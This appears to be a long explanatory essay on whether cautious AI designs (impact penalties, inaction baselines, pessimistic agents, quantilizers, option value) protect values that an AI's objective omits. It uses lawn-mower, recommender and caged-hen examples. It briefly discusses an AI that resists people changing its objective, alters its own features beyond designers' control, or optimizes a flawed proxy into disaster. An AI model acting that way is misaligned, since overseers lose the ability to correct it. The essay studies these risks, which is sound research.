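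Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. In the content example, the best total with well-being at 0 is about 17.3. A system that omits well-being will therefore make things worse if the total starts at 18, but may not if it starts at 12. The condition makes precise the premise that the present state already holds much of what matters. Neth connects it with Chesterton's Fence, the advice not to take down a fence until you know why somebody put it up.

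Neth also compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The omitted attributes are parties whose concerns the proxy doesn't represent, and the best bargain would not normally leave all of them with nothing. This comparison fits excluded beings well, because they are literally parties with no representative.

Neth measures the damage by subtracting the utility that the proxy achieves from the best possible utility. In the content example the difference is about 5.9, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much utility to find and maximize the true utility. With diversity and well-being fixed, the difference shrinks to about 0.5. So if an AI really could keep omitted attributes fixed, its designers would lose little by not knowing how much those attributes matter.

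### Help from a human overseer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend the model to let the person intervene at regular intervals, either changing the proxy or switching the robot off. In the worst case, this doesn't help, because between two interventions the robot could gain a tiny amount of an attribute the proxy includes while destroying an enormous amount of one it omits. The only plan that is safe against every such robot is to switch it off immediately.

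The prospects are better if the robot wastes nothing, so that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a mentioned one. The person can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of budget. At the start of the content example, these are revenue and engagement, because a small increase in either uses half as much of the budget as the same increase in diversity. The proxy therefore helps at first, but the person has to replace it before it starts to do harm. This requires that the robot neither change the world faster than people can react nor prevent them from changing its objective.

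Combining the two protections gives the strongest result in the paper. The robot keeps everything outside the proxy fixed, and in each round the person chooses a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest and lowest utility for their cost. If utility has no increasing returns and costs don't fall as an attribute grows, this process converges to the best state for the person. The content system gets there in four rounds if it finishes each one:

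| Round | Attributes in the proxy | State afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3, 3, 6, 6 | 18 |
| 1 | Revenue, diversity | 5.24, 3, 5.24, 6 | 19.49 |
| 2 | Engagement, well-being | 5.24, 4.74, 5.24, 4.74 | 19.97 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5, 5, 5.24, 4.74 | 19.99 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Neth objects that this requires the person to measure every attribute and to know how much each one matters in each state. Someone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The process also finds the best state only by the person's own standards. If the person doesn't care about hedgehogs, hedgehog welfare isn't an attribute in this model, so it can't be an omitted one.

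### When two states look the same

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot can keep omitted attributes fixed, and they acknowledge that this is difficult for "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". Neth thinks keeping them fixed may be impossible if nobody can measure them.

The difficulty is that an AI has to calculate the distance between the actual state and the baseline from its own description of the two states. Write φ(s) for the description of state s, and consider a mower that registers only bumps. In state A, it has hit a hedgehog, which crawls under a hedge and recovers. In state B, the hedgehog crawls under the hedge and dies. The mower registers one bump and then an empty lawn in both cases. Suppose also that the two states lead to the same observations from then on, whatever the mower does. Then

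φ(A) = φ(B), so d(φ(A), φ(baseline)) = d(φ(B), φ(baseline))

A different baseline doesn't help, because the penalty still depends only on the description. Measuring reachability doesn't help either, since the mower can reach the same described states from A as from B. Auxiliary goals also score descriptions, so the mower would expect the same reward from A as from B under each goal, however many it had. Worst-case planning can't distinguish A from B either, if every reward function under consideration scores the AI's descriptions. More computing power wouldn't change these results.

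The condition about future observations matters because a hedgehog's death might lead to more damaged plants, since hedgehogs eat slugs. A mower that tracked the plants and could predict this damage could distinguish the two states by their consequences. Penalties based on reachability or auxiliary goals might then respond to the difference, while a penalty that compared only the present descriptions would not.

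Designers also have reason to make descriptions less detailed because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an AI with overly fine-grained features may base its decisions on irrelevant differences. But a coarser description makes more states look the same, including some that differ morally. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI might predict better if it changed its own features. If it did, its designers would no longer control how fine those features are.

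Although the mower can't treat the hedgehog's death differently from its recovery, it could still avoid both. A penalty on every bump, for example, would protect hedgehogs along with flowerpots. Caution can therefore protect something the AI doesn't represent if the AI avoids a broader kind of change that includes the harm. However, the AI will then also avoid many harmless changes.

### Values tied to things the AI does track

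Supporters of impact penalties could reply that this is usually enough, because few values are completely unrelated to what an AI can observe. The best experimental results support them. The robot in Lavaland avoided lava that nobody had named because the lava produced unusual sensor readings. Random auxiliary goals protected a crate because the robot's description of its environment included the crate's position. Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of measurements relies on the same idea.

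But a connection that has held so far may not hold once an AI starts optimizing. Suppose that the content system can't measure well-being, but diversity and well-being have always risen and fallen together. The designers therefore have it keep diversity at 6 while it maximizes revenue and engagement. It takes everything it can from well-being:

| What stays fixed | Final state | Total |
|---|---|---|
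| Nothing | 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Diversity | 5.66, 5.66, 6, 0 | 17.3 |
| Diversity and well-being | 3.74, 3.74, 6, 6 | 19.5 |

Fixing diversity prevents most of the loss, but the result is still worse than the starting total of 18. Diversity and well-being had moved together in the past, when nothing was pushing them apart. Neth points out that the theorem about omitted attributes helps explain why correlations disappear under optimization, since the omitted attribute goes to its minimum whatever it used to be correlated with.

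If well-being could not fall without diversity falling too, keeping diversity fixed would also protect well-being. This protection depends on whether the AI can change one without the other, and a more capable AI will probably find more ways to do so. A connection that protects a value from a simple recommendation system may therefore fail with a more capable one, even if both use the same penalty.

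### Respecting precedent

An AI can also be cautious about anything that has never happened before. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. The agent selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across those models.

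At any step, the agent may instead let a mentor act for it, either a human or a program that people already know to be safe. The agent is more likely to defer when, under a model drawn at random from its beliefs, the mentor would earn much more than the agent's own cautious plan. It always defers if every plan would earn zero in the worst case.

This makes the agent avoid new events without anyone describing them. For a given event E, imagine a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model in its set, every plan that causes E has a worst case of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or defers. It doesn't need to know whether E is good or bad. Cohen and Hutter prove that

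P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the model in which E ends all reward. If w is 0.001 and β is 0.99999, the probability is at least 99%. With β at 0.99, the formula gives −9, which is no guarantee at all.

The theorem assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true model of the world and the model in which E ends all reward. It also assumes that actual rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a program can determine, within certain limits on computation, whether E has happened from the record of actions, observations and rewards. The guarantee doesn't cover actions the mentor takes, and running the agent takes far too much computation unless its set of models is very simple. But the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that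 it defers approaches zero.

The theorem covers only events that leave a trace in the record, so it doesn't cover a hedgehog's death that leaves none. But the record includes the agent's own actions, and this offers some protection against harms that the agent can't observe. Cohen and Hutter show that, with β close enough to 1, the agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take in the same circumstances, provided a program can identify such actions from the record. If the mentor always stops mowing at dusk, a sufficiently pessimistic mower will probably never mow at night, and the mentor's habit then protects hedgehogs even if the mower has no concept of them.

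This is the best theoretical support for the idea that caution can protect what an AI doesn't represent, but its standard of safety is precedent. Once the mentor has mowed at night, the guarantee against a first occurrence no longer applies to night mowing. The theorem could still apply to a new total, such as a hundredth night of mowing, but only if β were high enough for that event too, and the mentor might reach that total first.

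The agent can also change how often it does familiar things. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. This is sensible for coins, but if a mentor mows equally often by day and by night, and mowing at night earns more reward, the agent may mow more often at night, when hedgehogs are active, without ever doing anything new.

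### A proxy that omits nothing

Adding the missing value to the AI's objective may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a complete list of attributes isn't enough. The paper discusses Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modeled only proxies that leave something out, and analyzes proxies that reward every attribute people care about but trade them off differently than people do.

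If people would hate even one state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead a powerful enough optimizer to that state. For example, a restaurant AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The content system can do worse with a proxy that counts all four attributes than with the one that left out two. If the complete proxy gives revenue 100 times the weight of each other attribute, the system ends with almost 10 units of revenue and about 0.1 of each of the other three. The total is 10.3, compared with 14.1 for the incomplete proxy.

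A proxy can also match human values in almost every case and still lead to disaster. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railroad switches, which can be set in four combinations. The AI values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. If it optimizes hard enough, it will cause the crash even though it values the other three correctly.

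These results show that disastrous proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show how likely training is to produce one. One of their proofs adds a narrow spike of value at the worst possible state, and they don't consider the resulting proxy particularly natural.

Caution can do much more when the AI tracks everything and only the weights are wrong. Suppose the content system still counts revenue 100 times as heavily, but no attribute may move more than 1 unit from where it started. It then ends at 4, 4, 5.83 and 5.83, for a total of 19.7, which is better than the starting total and far better than 10.3. The limit works because the system can measure how far each attribute has moved. Giving an AI a feature for injured hedgehogs is therefore worthwhile even if nobody knows how to weight it, because a limit on change can then apply to that feature.

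### Limiting how hard the AI optimizes

Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure, and they suggest quantilizers as one way to do it. A quantilizer ranks the available actions and picks one at random from the best few percent, instead of always taking the best.

Picking at random from the top 1% of ordinary actions can protect a value that the AI doesn't represent. Suppose that one in 10,000 ordinary actions would seriously harm a hedgehog. Even if every harmful action is in the top 1%, the AI has only a 1% chance of picking one. This is true even if the AI can't recognize the harm, but it depends on harmful actions being rare. If one in 50 ordinary actions harmed a hedgehog, every action in the top 1% could be harmful.

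Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about keeping an AI close to a starting policy. They first show that, in their model, a very capable AI with a fixed objective based on outcomes needs an enormous amount of information about what people want. It must be able to identify a safe outcome and also alternatives, because any particular outcome will probably be unattainable. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others, but they expect the problem to remain when some generalization is possible.

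They then consider an AI that maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − distance from the starting policies

where λ controls how hard it optimizes. The starting policies contain no information about the world or about what people want, and they are the best policies of that kind. If some of them would in fact turn out better than others, then even a tiny amount of information is enough for some proxy to improve on them at some value of λ. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". It offers some hope for incomplete objectives, but it doesn't tell a designer which proxy or which value of λ to use.

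Neth considers a more practical rule, which is to optimize a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. People wouldn't have to measure every attribute, but they would have to notice the decline. Neth warns that the damage may appear late, and that a decline may have causes unrelated to the AI. The rule also depends on what the people watching notice. If a robot mower is killing the hedgehogs in a garden, the owner may see only a well-kept lawn and leave it running.

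## Is large, unfamiliar change more likely to harm than to help?

The cautious robot in Lavaland and the pessimistic agent described by Cohen and Hutter both give up unfamiliar benefits to avoid unfamiliar harms. This makes sense if large, unfamiliar changes mostly do harm, which is the second premise of the bet on the status quo. Philosophers and economists have long argued about similar claims, mostly without AI in mind.

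### Random changes to something that works

Suppose a house has ten rooms, each with its own thermostat, and we measure its discomfort by squaring the number of degrees by which each room is off and adding up the results. Every room is 1 degree too cold, and someone moves each thermostat half a degree up or down at random. The house becomes more comfortable only if at least seven of the ten changes are upward, which has about a 17% chance of happening. If the changes are 1.5 degrees each, at least nine have to be upward.

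| How cold each room is | Chance that random half-degree changes help | Chance that random 1.5-degree changes help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree too cold | 17% | 1% |
| 10 degrees too cold | 38% | 38% |

Random half-degree changes add 2.5 to the total discomfort on average in either house. That increases the total by a quarter in the house that is nearly right, but by only 1/400 in the cold house. The premise is therefore strong for something that has many parts and is already close to its best, and weak for something far from it.

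One reason to think a state is close to its best is that people have long adjusted it to suit themselves, as they adjust a thermostat when they feel cold. Natural selection is another, since it can adapt living things to conditions nobody made, such as the oxygen in the air. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, accept the argument from natural selection for the ratio of heart size to body size, since selection would have removed a worse ratio. But they give four reasons why this argument often fails. Surroundings change, so a taste for sugar that once prevented starvation now leads to obesity. The drawbacks of a trait change too, since a larger brain needs more food, which used to be scarce. Evolution may never have produced the best design. And it selects for reproduction, which can favor cruelty and cheating as well as traits that make lives go better.

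An AI chooses changes that serve its objective. For a value that the objective omits, those changes may be no better than random ones, and they will be worse if the AI can gain by taking resources that the value depends on.

### Fences and old customs

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who opposed the French Revolution, thought that long-lasting institutions reflect the experience of many generations. People may keep a custom because it works, even if they can't explain why. A reformer's failure to find a reason for a custom is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

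In a 1912 book quoted by ISI, an American conservative educational institute, the British politician Hugh Cecil lists hatred of injustice to individuals during political or social reform among Burke's main convictions. This gave Burke another reason for caution, which applies even to a reform that succeeds, because the reform may wrong people along the way.

G. K. Chesterton's advice about the fence is less conservative than it may sound, because it asks the reformer to wait only until they understand the fence. A simple impact penalty has no such end point, because it penalizes the AI equally for removing the fence no matter how well the AI understands it.

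We can know the purpose of a custom without knowing whether that purpose is good. A custom lasts if the people with the power to change it are content with it, so its survival is mainly evidence that it suits them. A hedge that farmers keep to hold in their sheep may also shelter hedgehogs, and this unplanned benefit is a reason to hesitate before digging up the hedge. But if wire fencing became cheaper, farmers might replace the hedge, and nothing in the custom would protect the hedgehogs.

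### The reversal test

People often prefer the status quo even without reasons like these. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including its present service. Of the customers with more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

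Bostrom and Ord reserve the term "status quo bias" for an irrational preference of this kind. They propose a way to detect it:

1. Someone judges that changing a parameter in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same person about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If that also seems bad, the person has to explain why the present value is better than those on either side.
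4. If the person has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Their example is human intelligence. Many people think that safely raising it would do more harm than good, but few of them would want to lower it. This commits them to the view that intelligence now happens to be at a local optimum, where a small change either way makes things worse. Most values of most parameters are not local optima, so this view needs a defense.

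The same feature of the world can pass the test for one value and fail it for another. For example, an AI proposes to let a lawn grow to 8 centimeters, and the owner, who keeps it at 5, objects. The owner would also object to 3, but can explain why, having tried several heights and liked 5 best. That explanation doesn't show that 5 centimeters suits hedgehogs, because nobody considered them when choosing the height.

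Transition costs and risk can also be reasons to keep the status quo. Switching the United States to the metric system might cost more than it is worth, even if metric units are better. As for risk, Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty favors the status quo only if the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could have listed some dangers, but it could not have imagined literature or science. Unfamiliar benefits may be harder to picture than unfamiliar harms, which would make caution look better than it is.

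The reversal test weakens the claim that the present is best, but it doesn't show that an AI's blind changes would be improvements. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum than a narrow one. If a house is 1 degree too cold, raising or lowering the temperature by 5 degrees would make things worse, and thinking so isn't biased. The test also doesn't show which direction is better. If an AI doesn't represent hedgehogs, learning that the grass is probably not at the best height for them gives it no reason to choose 8 centimeters over 3.

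Clarke (2016) also argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that defenders of the status quo can provide the explanation it requires in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the bias itself may have some lasting adaptive value. That is possible, but the electricity survey shows that a preference for the status quo can depend very little on what the status quo is.

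### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord's second test includes transition costs and risk in the comparison. Suppose a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Most people would agree to use a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and if nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this. But people then end up in the same position as if they had used the therapy without ever being poisoned, which is a strong reason to think the therapy would have been good in that case too.

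The test separates two meanings of "status quo", which can be the present level of intelligence or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The baselines of side-effect penalties differ in the same way, and each gives the wrong answer at one stage of the story. An AI that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to provide the therapy, but later it also has a reason to add poison. An AI with a stepwise inaction baseline leaves the fading poison alone, but it is penalized for providing the therapy at the beginning.

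The same reasoning works for animals. If a hard winter threatened the hedgehogs in a park, people might put out food for them. When the weather improved, they might see no reason to stop, even if continuing would mean more hedgehogs than before. In that case, they have some reason to put out food in ordinary winters too. The tests can help people examine their own caution, but these judgments require caring about the hedgehogs, so an AI can't apply the tests to a value it doesn't have.

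### Keeping what is valuable

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. His argument still applies when people know that a change would be an improvement, whereas the second premise is about risk and gives no reason for caution in that case.

Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, finds three ideas in it. A thing can matter to people because of their relationship with it. A thing can also matter as the particular thing it is, apart from the amount of value it contains. And people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. Cohen's main interest is in particular things, and he doesn't think that the reason to keep them is absolute. Bader expresses the trade-off as a rule for replacing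 x with y:

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y stand for the value each thing has in itself, and Δ(x) is the extra weight that x gets because it exists. If a building has a value of 10 and an extra weight of 3, a replacement has to be worth more than 13.

Bader shows that this leads to odd results. Suppose one possible replacement is worth 12 and another 14. The rule permits only the one worth 14. But if someone mistakenly puts up the building worth 12, it gets an extra weight of 3 because it now exists. Only a building worth more than 15 could then replace it, so the mistaken building should stay. Bader thinks a more promising approach is to say that existing things have a status people must respect, rather than extra value.

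Cohen also doesn't say what to do about existing things that are bad. If they are given extra negative weight because they already exist, people could make the world steadily worse while each step looked like progress. For example, if the extra weight is 3 points, something worth −10 would count as −13, so replacing it with something worth −12 would look like an improvement. The replacement would then count as −15, so replacing it with something worth −14 would look like another improvement.

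Other philosophers explain the appeal of Cohen's view in more ordinary ways. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can account for many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value. For Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, the reason to preserve things in our lives comes from our attachment to them, because breaking an attachment hurts. People can also become attached to things of roughly neutral value.

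### A partial rescue

Cohen's view gives defenders of the status quo a new answer to the reversal test. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer a state because it is the status quo, without assuming that this is irrational. Someone who opposes both higher and lower intelligence could say that either change would damage an existing way of life worth keeping. If Cohen is right, this is a genuine reason to oppose both changes, but Nebel calls it a "partial rescue" because the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh it.

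Nebel gives the example of the biblical Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. The new children don't make up for the loss of the ones who died. But Nebel doesn't think that something's existence alone is a reason to keep it. He imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, with new signs, new habits and no accidents. It would be strange to refuse just because people drive on the left now.

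Cohen's principle applies only to things of value, so anyone who follows it has to be able to recognize them. An AI that preserved everything would treat the side of the road people drive on the same way as Job's children. Nebel adds that in cases of injustice or harm, the status quo preserves bad things, so the principle gives no support to keeping it. He doesn't defend the principle against objections. He concludes that if it is true, a preference for the status quo can be fully rational in some cases, which is a much weaker claim than a general safeguard would need.

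### What waiting is worth

Economists have a better argument for caution, one that doesn't assume change is usually harmful. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published it in 1974. They considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land, where development is permanent and people will know more about its effects later.

Suppose a change yields 5 but has a 0.2 chance of destroying something worth 20. Acting now is worth

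5 − 0.2 × 20 = 1

on average, so a simple calculation favors the change. Now suppose that waiting will reveal whether the change is destructive. There is a 0.8 chance that it is safe, in which case people go ahead and gain 5. Otherwise they leave things alone and gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4

minus the cost of delay. It beats acting now only if the delay costs less than 3. This cost includes any harm that continues in the meantime.

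The difference of 3 is the option value, which environmental economists also call quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that it can't be negative, since people who learn more before choosing can still make the choice they would have made anyway. This holds even for people who aren't averse to risk. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for business investment, which is that a firm should make a permanent investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

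In this example the change is safe four times out of five, but waiting can still be right because people who wait too long can make the change later. If they act too soon, they can't get back what they destroyed.

All of this depends on learning something. If waiting reveals a destructive effect only with probability q, the gain from waiting falls to 3q:

| Chance of discovering the harm in time | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Waiting wins if the delay costs less than |
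|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 1 | Never |

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. This is a serious problem for values that an AI omits. If a company delays its new mower for a year to study the effect on lawns, it will learn a lot about lawns. But if nobody looks for hedgehogs, the delay won't reveal whether the mower harms them, so it won't make the eventual decision any better for them.

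Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where acting early may commit money that can't be recovered, but delay allows irreversible warming. In such cases, the argument doesn't automatically favor doing less.

The original result covered all-or-nothing choices and cases in which benefits rise in a straight line. Later economists found conditions under which the prospect of learning could make people commit more at the start instead of less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that some of these conditions are stricter than necessary, and that the real exceptions are special and probably unimportant in practice. Even if they are right, option value may matter less than other factors in a particular case. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty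 justified conserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than valuing the forest correctly.

### When nobody can list what might go wrong

In the example, people know that the change might destroy something worth 20, and they know how likely this is. For an unmodeled moral feature, nobody has these numbers. Write p for the chance that the change destroys something and L for the value of what it destroys. As long as L is more than 5 and acting now would still be worthwhile on average, then

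gain from waiting = p × q × (L − 5)

With p at 0.2, q at 1 and L at 20, this gives 3, as before. If people can't say what they might destroy, they have to guess p, q and L.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) study how to reason about possibilities one hasn't thought of. They open with a single-minded conservationist who could release a moth. She may list many effects of the release and still miss the one that turns out to matter. Philosophers use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider a possibility that had not occurred to one before. Awareness growth is surprising by nature, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn which kinds of situation make it likely. In a later article, they describe life-changing decisions as ones in which a person expects awareness growth.

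This supports part of the argument. If earlier releases of insects often had effects that nobody had listed, the conservationist has a reason to expect another surprise, even though she can't describe it. Unfamiliarity is then evidence that she would learn something by waiting. Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, because she couldn't undo a release that turned out badly, but she can usually still benefit from a good surprise later, apart from what she loses through the delay.

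Past surprises are a much poorer guide to L. If she allows for an unlimited loss, almost any delay will seem worthwhile, and she will never release a moth or do anything else new. If she caps the loss at 5, she has no reason to wait. The designer of the robot in Lavaland faced the same choice when deciding how bad lava could be.

The record of past surprises also contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth recording. A mower company may have a long list of unexpected problems with cables, slopes and wet grass. If nobody reported injured animals, the list will make it seem that surprises are usually minor.

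Philosophers disagree about whether standard probability theory can handle awareness growth. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that it can, because becoming aware of something means becoming able to make finer distinctions. On this view, the probability a mower assigns to hitting a bump already includes the probability of hitting a hedgehog, even if the mower can't yet distinguish one kind of bump from another. When it learns to tell hedgehogs from flowerpots, it divides the probability of a bump between them. This is an attractive account of what the mower would learn, but it doesn't help the mower before then, when it assigns the same value to every kind of bump.

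Learning also has to change what the AI does. An AI with a fixed objective can learn everything about hedgehogs and still mow as before. Waiting protects an omitted value only if someone is able and willing to revise the objective.

### Trying things out

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive over time whether or not anyone developed a piece of land. But information often doesn't arrive on its own. People may have to try a change to find out what it does, and in those cases an AI that avoids every change also prevents them from learning.

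Suppose that in the earlier example waiting reveals nothing, but a small trial costing 0.5 would show whether the change is destructive. The trial raises the expected value from 1 to 3.5. Or suppose people can make the whole change and, if it turns out to be harmful, undo it completely at a cost of 2. Acting now is then worth

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.6

and waiting, even if it would reveal everything, is better only if the delay costs less than 0.4. When a change is easy to undo, there is little reason to put it off just because it is large or unfamiliar.

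Few changes are completely reversible or completely permanent. According to the forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, how reversible a change is depends on how far its effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. The post also warns that delay can mean missing the time when an action would have worked.

Experiments may matter even more for moral questions than for factual ones. A town could ban mowing at night for one summer and allow it again in the autumn. Some residents might see hedgehogs in their gardens for the first time and decide that they care about them, which they would not have learned from a study of lawns. An AI penalized for any departure from the starting state would count the ban as a change to avoid, unless the penalty ignored reversible changes.

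An experiment can be reversible for a population but not for the individuals in it. If a trial of a new mower kills some hedgehogs, the population may recover within a few years, and a count would then show no lasting effect, but the animals that died would not come back. Rasmussen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their mowers on hedgehogs that were already dead.

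## What if the present state already harms beings left out of the AI's values?

The case for caution assumes that the present contains something worth protecting, but the present may already harm some of the beings left out of an AI's values. In an invented example, an AI manages a barn of 10,000 caged hens. Its task is to produce eggs cheaply, and its values don't include the hens' welfare. It tracks which cages are occupied and which doors are open because it needs this information to run the barn. If the AI does nothing, automatic feeders keep the hens alive in their cages.

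### The barn under three kinds of caution

Shah and colleagues assume that people have shaped their surroundings to suit themselves, which is largely true of the farmer. Suppose that each evening she would latch all the doors with probability 0.95 if she wants the hens caged, and with probability 0.5 if she doesn't mind either way. By the same calculation as for the vase, ten evenings of latched doors raise the AI's probability that she wants the hens caged from 0.5 to about 0.998. The AI is probably right about what she wants, but it has learned nothing about what would be good for the hens.

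The AI may also mistake a means for an end, as the algorithm did with the batteries. Because cages and eggs always go together in this barn, the AI could infer that the farmer values the cages themselves. It might then oppose an open barn that would give her just as many eggs at the same cost. It could even extend the practice, as the robot did when it picked more apples. If it finds half the cages full, it may infer that the farmer wants them all full and order more hens.

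Inverse reward design depends on what the barns looked like when the designer wrote the reward. Suppose all the hens in the training barns were caged. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to a feature of every plan in training doesn't change what the AI concludes about the true reward. Caged hens were part of every plan, so the training barns give no evidence about whether caging is good or bad. The AI should be as unsure about cages as it is about loose hens.

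The AI's choice then depends on the reference point. Suppose a caged flock is worth 10 points less than a loose one, the same, or 10 points more, and opening the cages saves 2 points of labor.

| Reference point | Keep the cages: worst case | Open the cages: worst case | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caged flock, as in training | 0 | −8 | Keep |
| Loose flock | −10 | +2 | Open |

The AI therefore keeps the cages when it uses the reference point that worked best in Lavaland. It keeps them because they are familiar, though it has no evidence that they are good.

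If the AI measures how many hens are loose, a side-effect penalty depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Hens stay caged | AI opens the cages | AI recaptures hens it released | AI recaptures hens a visitor released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No penalty | Penalty | Removes the penalty | Removes the penalty |
| Inaction from the start | No penalty | Penalty | Removes the penalty | Adds a penalty |
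| Stepwise inaction | No penalty | Penalty | Adds a penalty | Adds a penalty |

The AI incurs no penalty for continued caging under any of these baselines. The inaction baseline also gives the AI a reason to put back hens that the farmer has just asked it to release, which is the offsetting problem again. The stepwise baseline protects hens once they are out, but it still discourages the AI from letting them out. A deviation measure that ignores reversible changes would hinder reform less, because the AI could reverse a release inside a closed barn by rounding up the hens.

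Combining the methods would do little to correct the error, since they all use the barn's current state as their baseline. They still have some value for the hens, because they would discourage the AI from putting twice as many in each cage to save money. That crowding would be unfamiliar and would depart from the baseline. Whether caution is good for the hens depends on which changes it prevents.

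### How good does the present have to be?

Suppose that the excluded beings fare well now, at +10, with probability p, and badly, at −40, otherwise. A change would leave them at 0 in either case. Holding still is then worth

10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

on average, which is better than 0 only if p exceeds 0.8. The threshold depends on how bad the bad case is compared with the good one. With −10 in place of −40 it would be 0.5, and with −90 it would be 0.9.

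In this example, a risk-averse planner that gave the hens weight would also open the cages, because leaving them shut has a worst outcome of −40, compared with 0 for opening them. The cages stay shut because the AI's values leave out the hens, not because the AI is cautious.

The result changes if the change itself could hurt beings who are already badly off:

| What the change does to beings now at −40 | Holding still is better if p exceeds |
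|---|---|
| Raises them to 0 | 0.8 |
| Raises them to −20 | 0.67 |
| Raises them to −30 | 0.5 |
| Lowers them to −100 | Always better |

In the last row, p doesn't matter because preserving the status quo is better for the beings whether they fare well or badly now. Change would take beings at +10 down to 0 and beings at −40 down to −100. So a terrible present justifies change only if the change is likely to help.

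Suppose we know that the hens' welfare is −40, and that a change would raise it to 0 with probability q and otherwise lower it to −100. The change improves their welfare on average only if q is above 0.6. A farmer who redesigns the barn for the hens' sake can probably achieve a higher q. An AI that ignores the hens has no reason to pick changes that help them, and if crowding saves money, q may be far lower. So it may be right both to open the cages and to stop this AI from redesigning the barn on its own initiative.

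### Farmed animals, wild animals and digital minds

People disagree about p for real hens. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* lists some moral beliefs one might want to give an AI, with a degree of confidence in each. It gives a 10% credence that hens in battery cages lead net-positive lives. With p at 0.1, holding still is worth −35, compared with 0 for a change that ended the caging without making anything worse. The 10% is an illustration from an animal advocacy group, not a measurement. But to defend the cages on these numbers, someone has to be more than 80% confident that the hens' lives are good.

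How much a hen matters compared with a person is even less certain. Anima International reports one estimate that the range of welfare a human can experience is between one and about 100,000 times that of a chicken. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 0.8 threshold, because dividing both +10 and −40 by the same number doesn't change it. But it matters a great deal when people decide how much they would pay for a reform.

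Even a low estimate of how conscious animals are can imply a large harm, because farming involves so many of them. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, notes that the United States slaughters about a hundred million pigs each year. If a pig is only a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this slaughter would be comparable to killing a million people a year.

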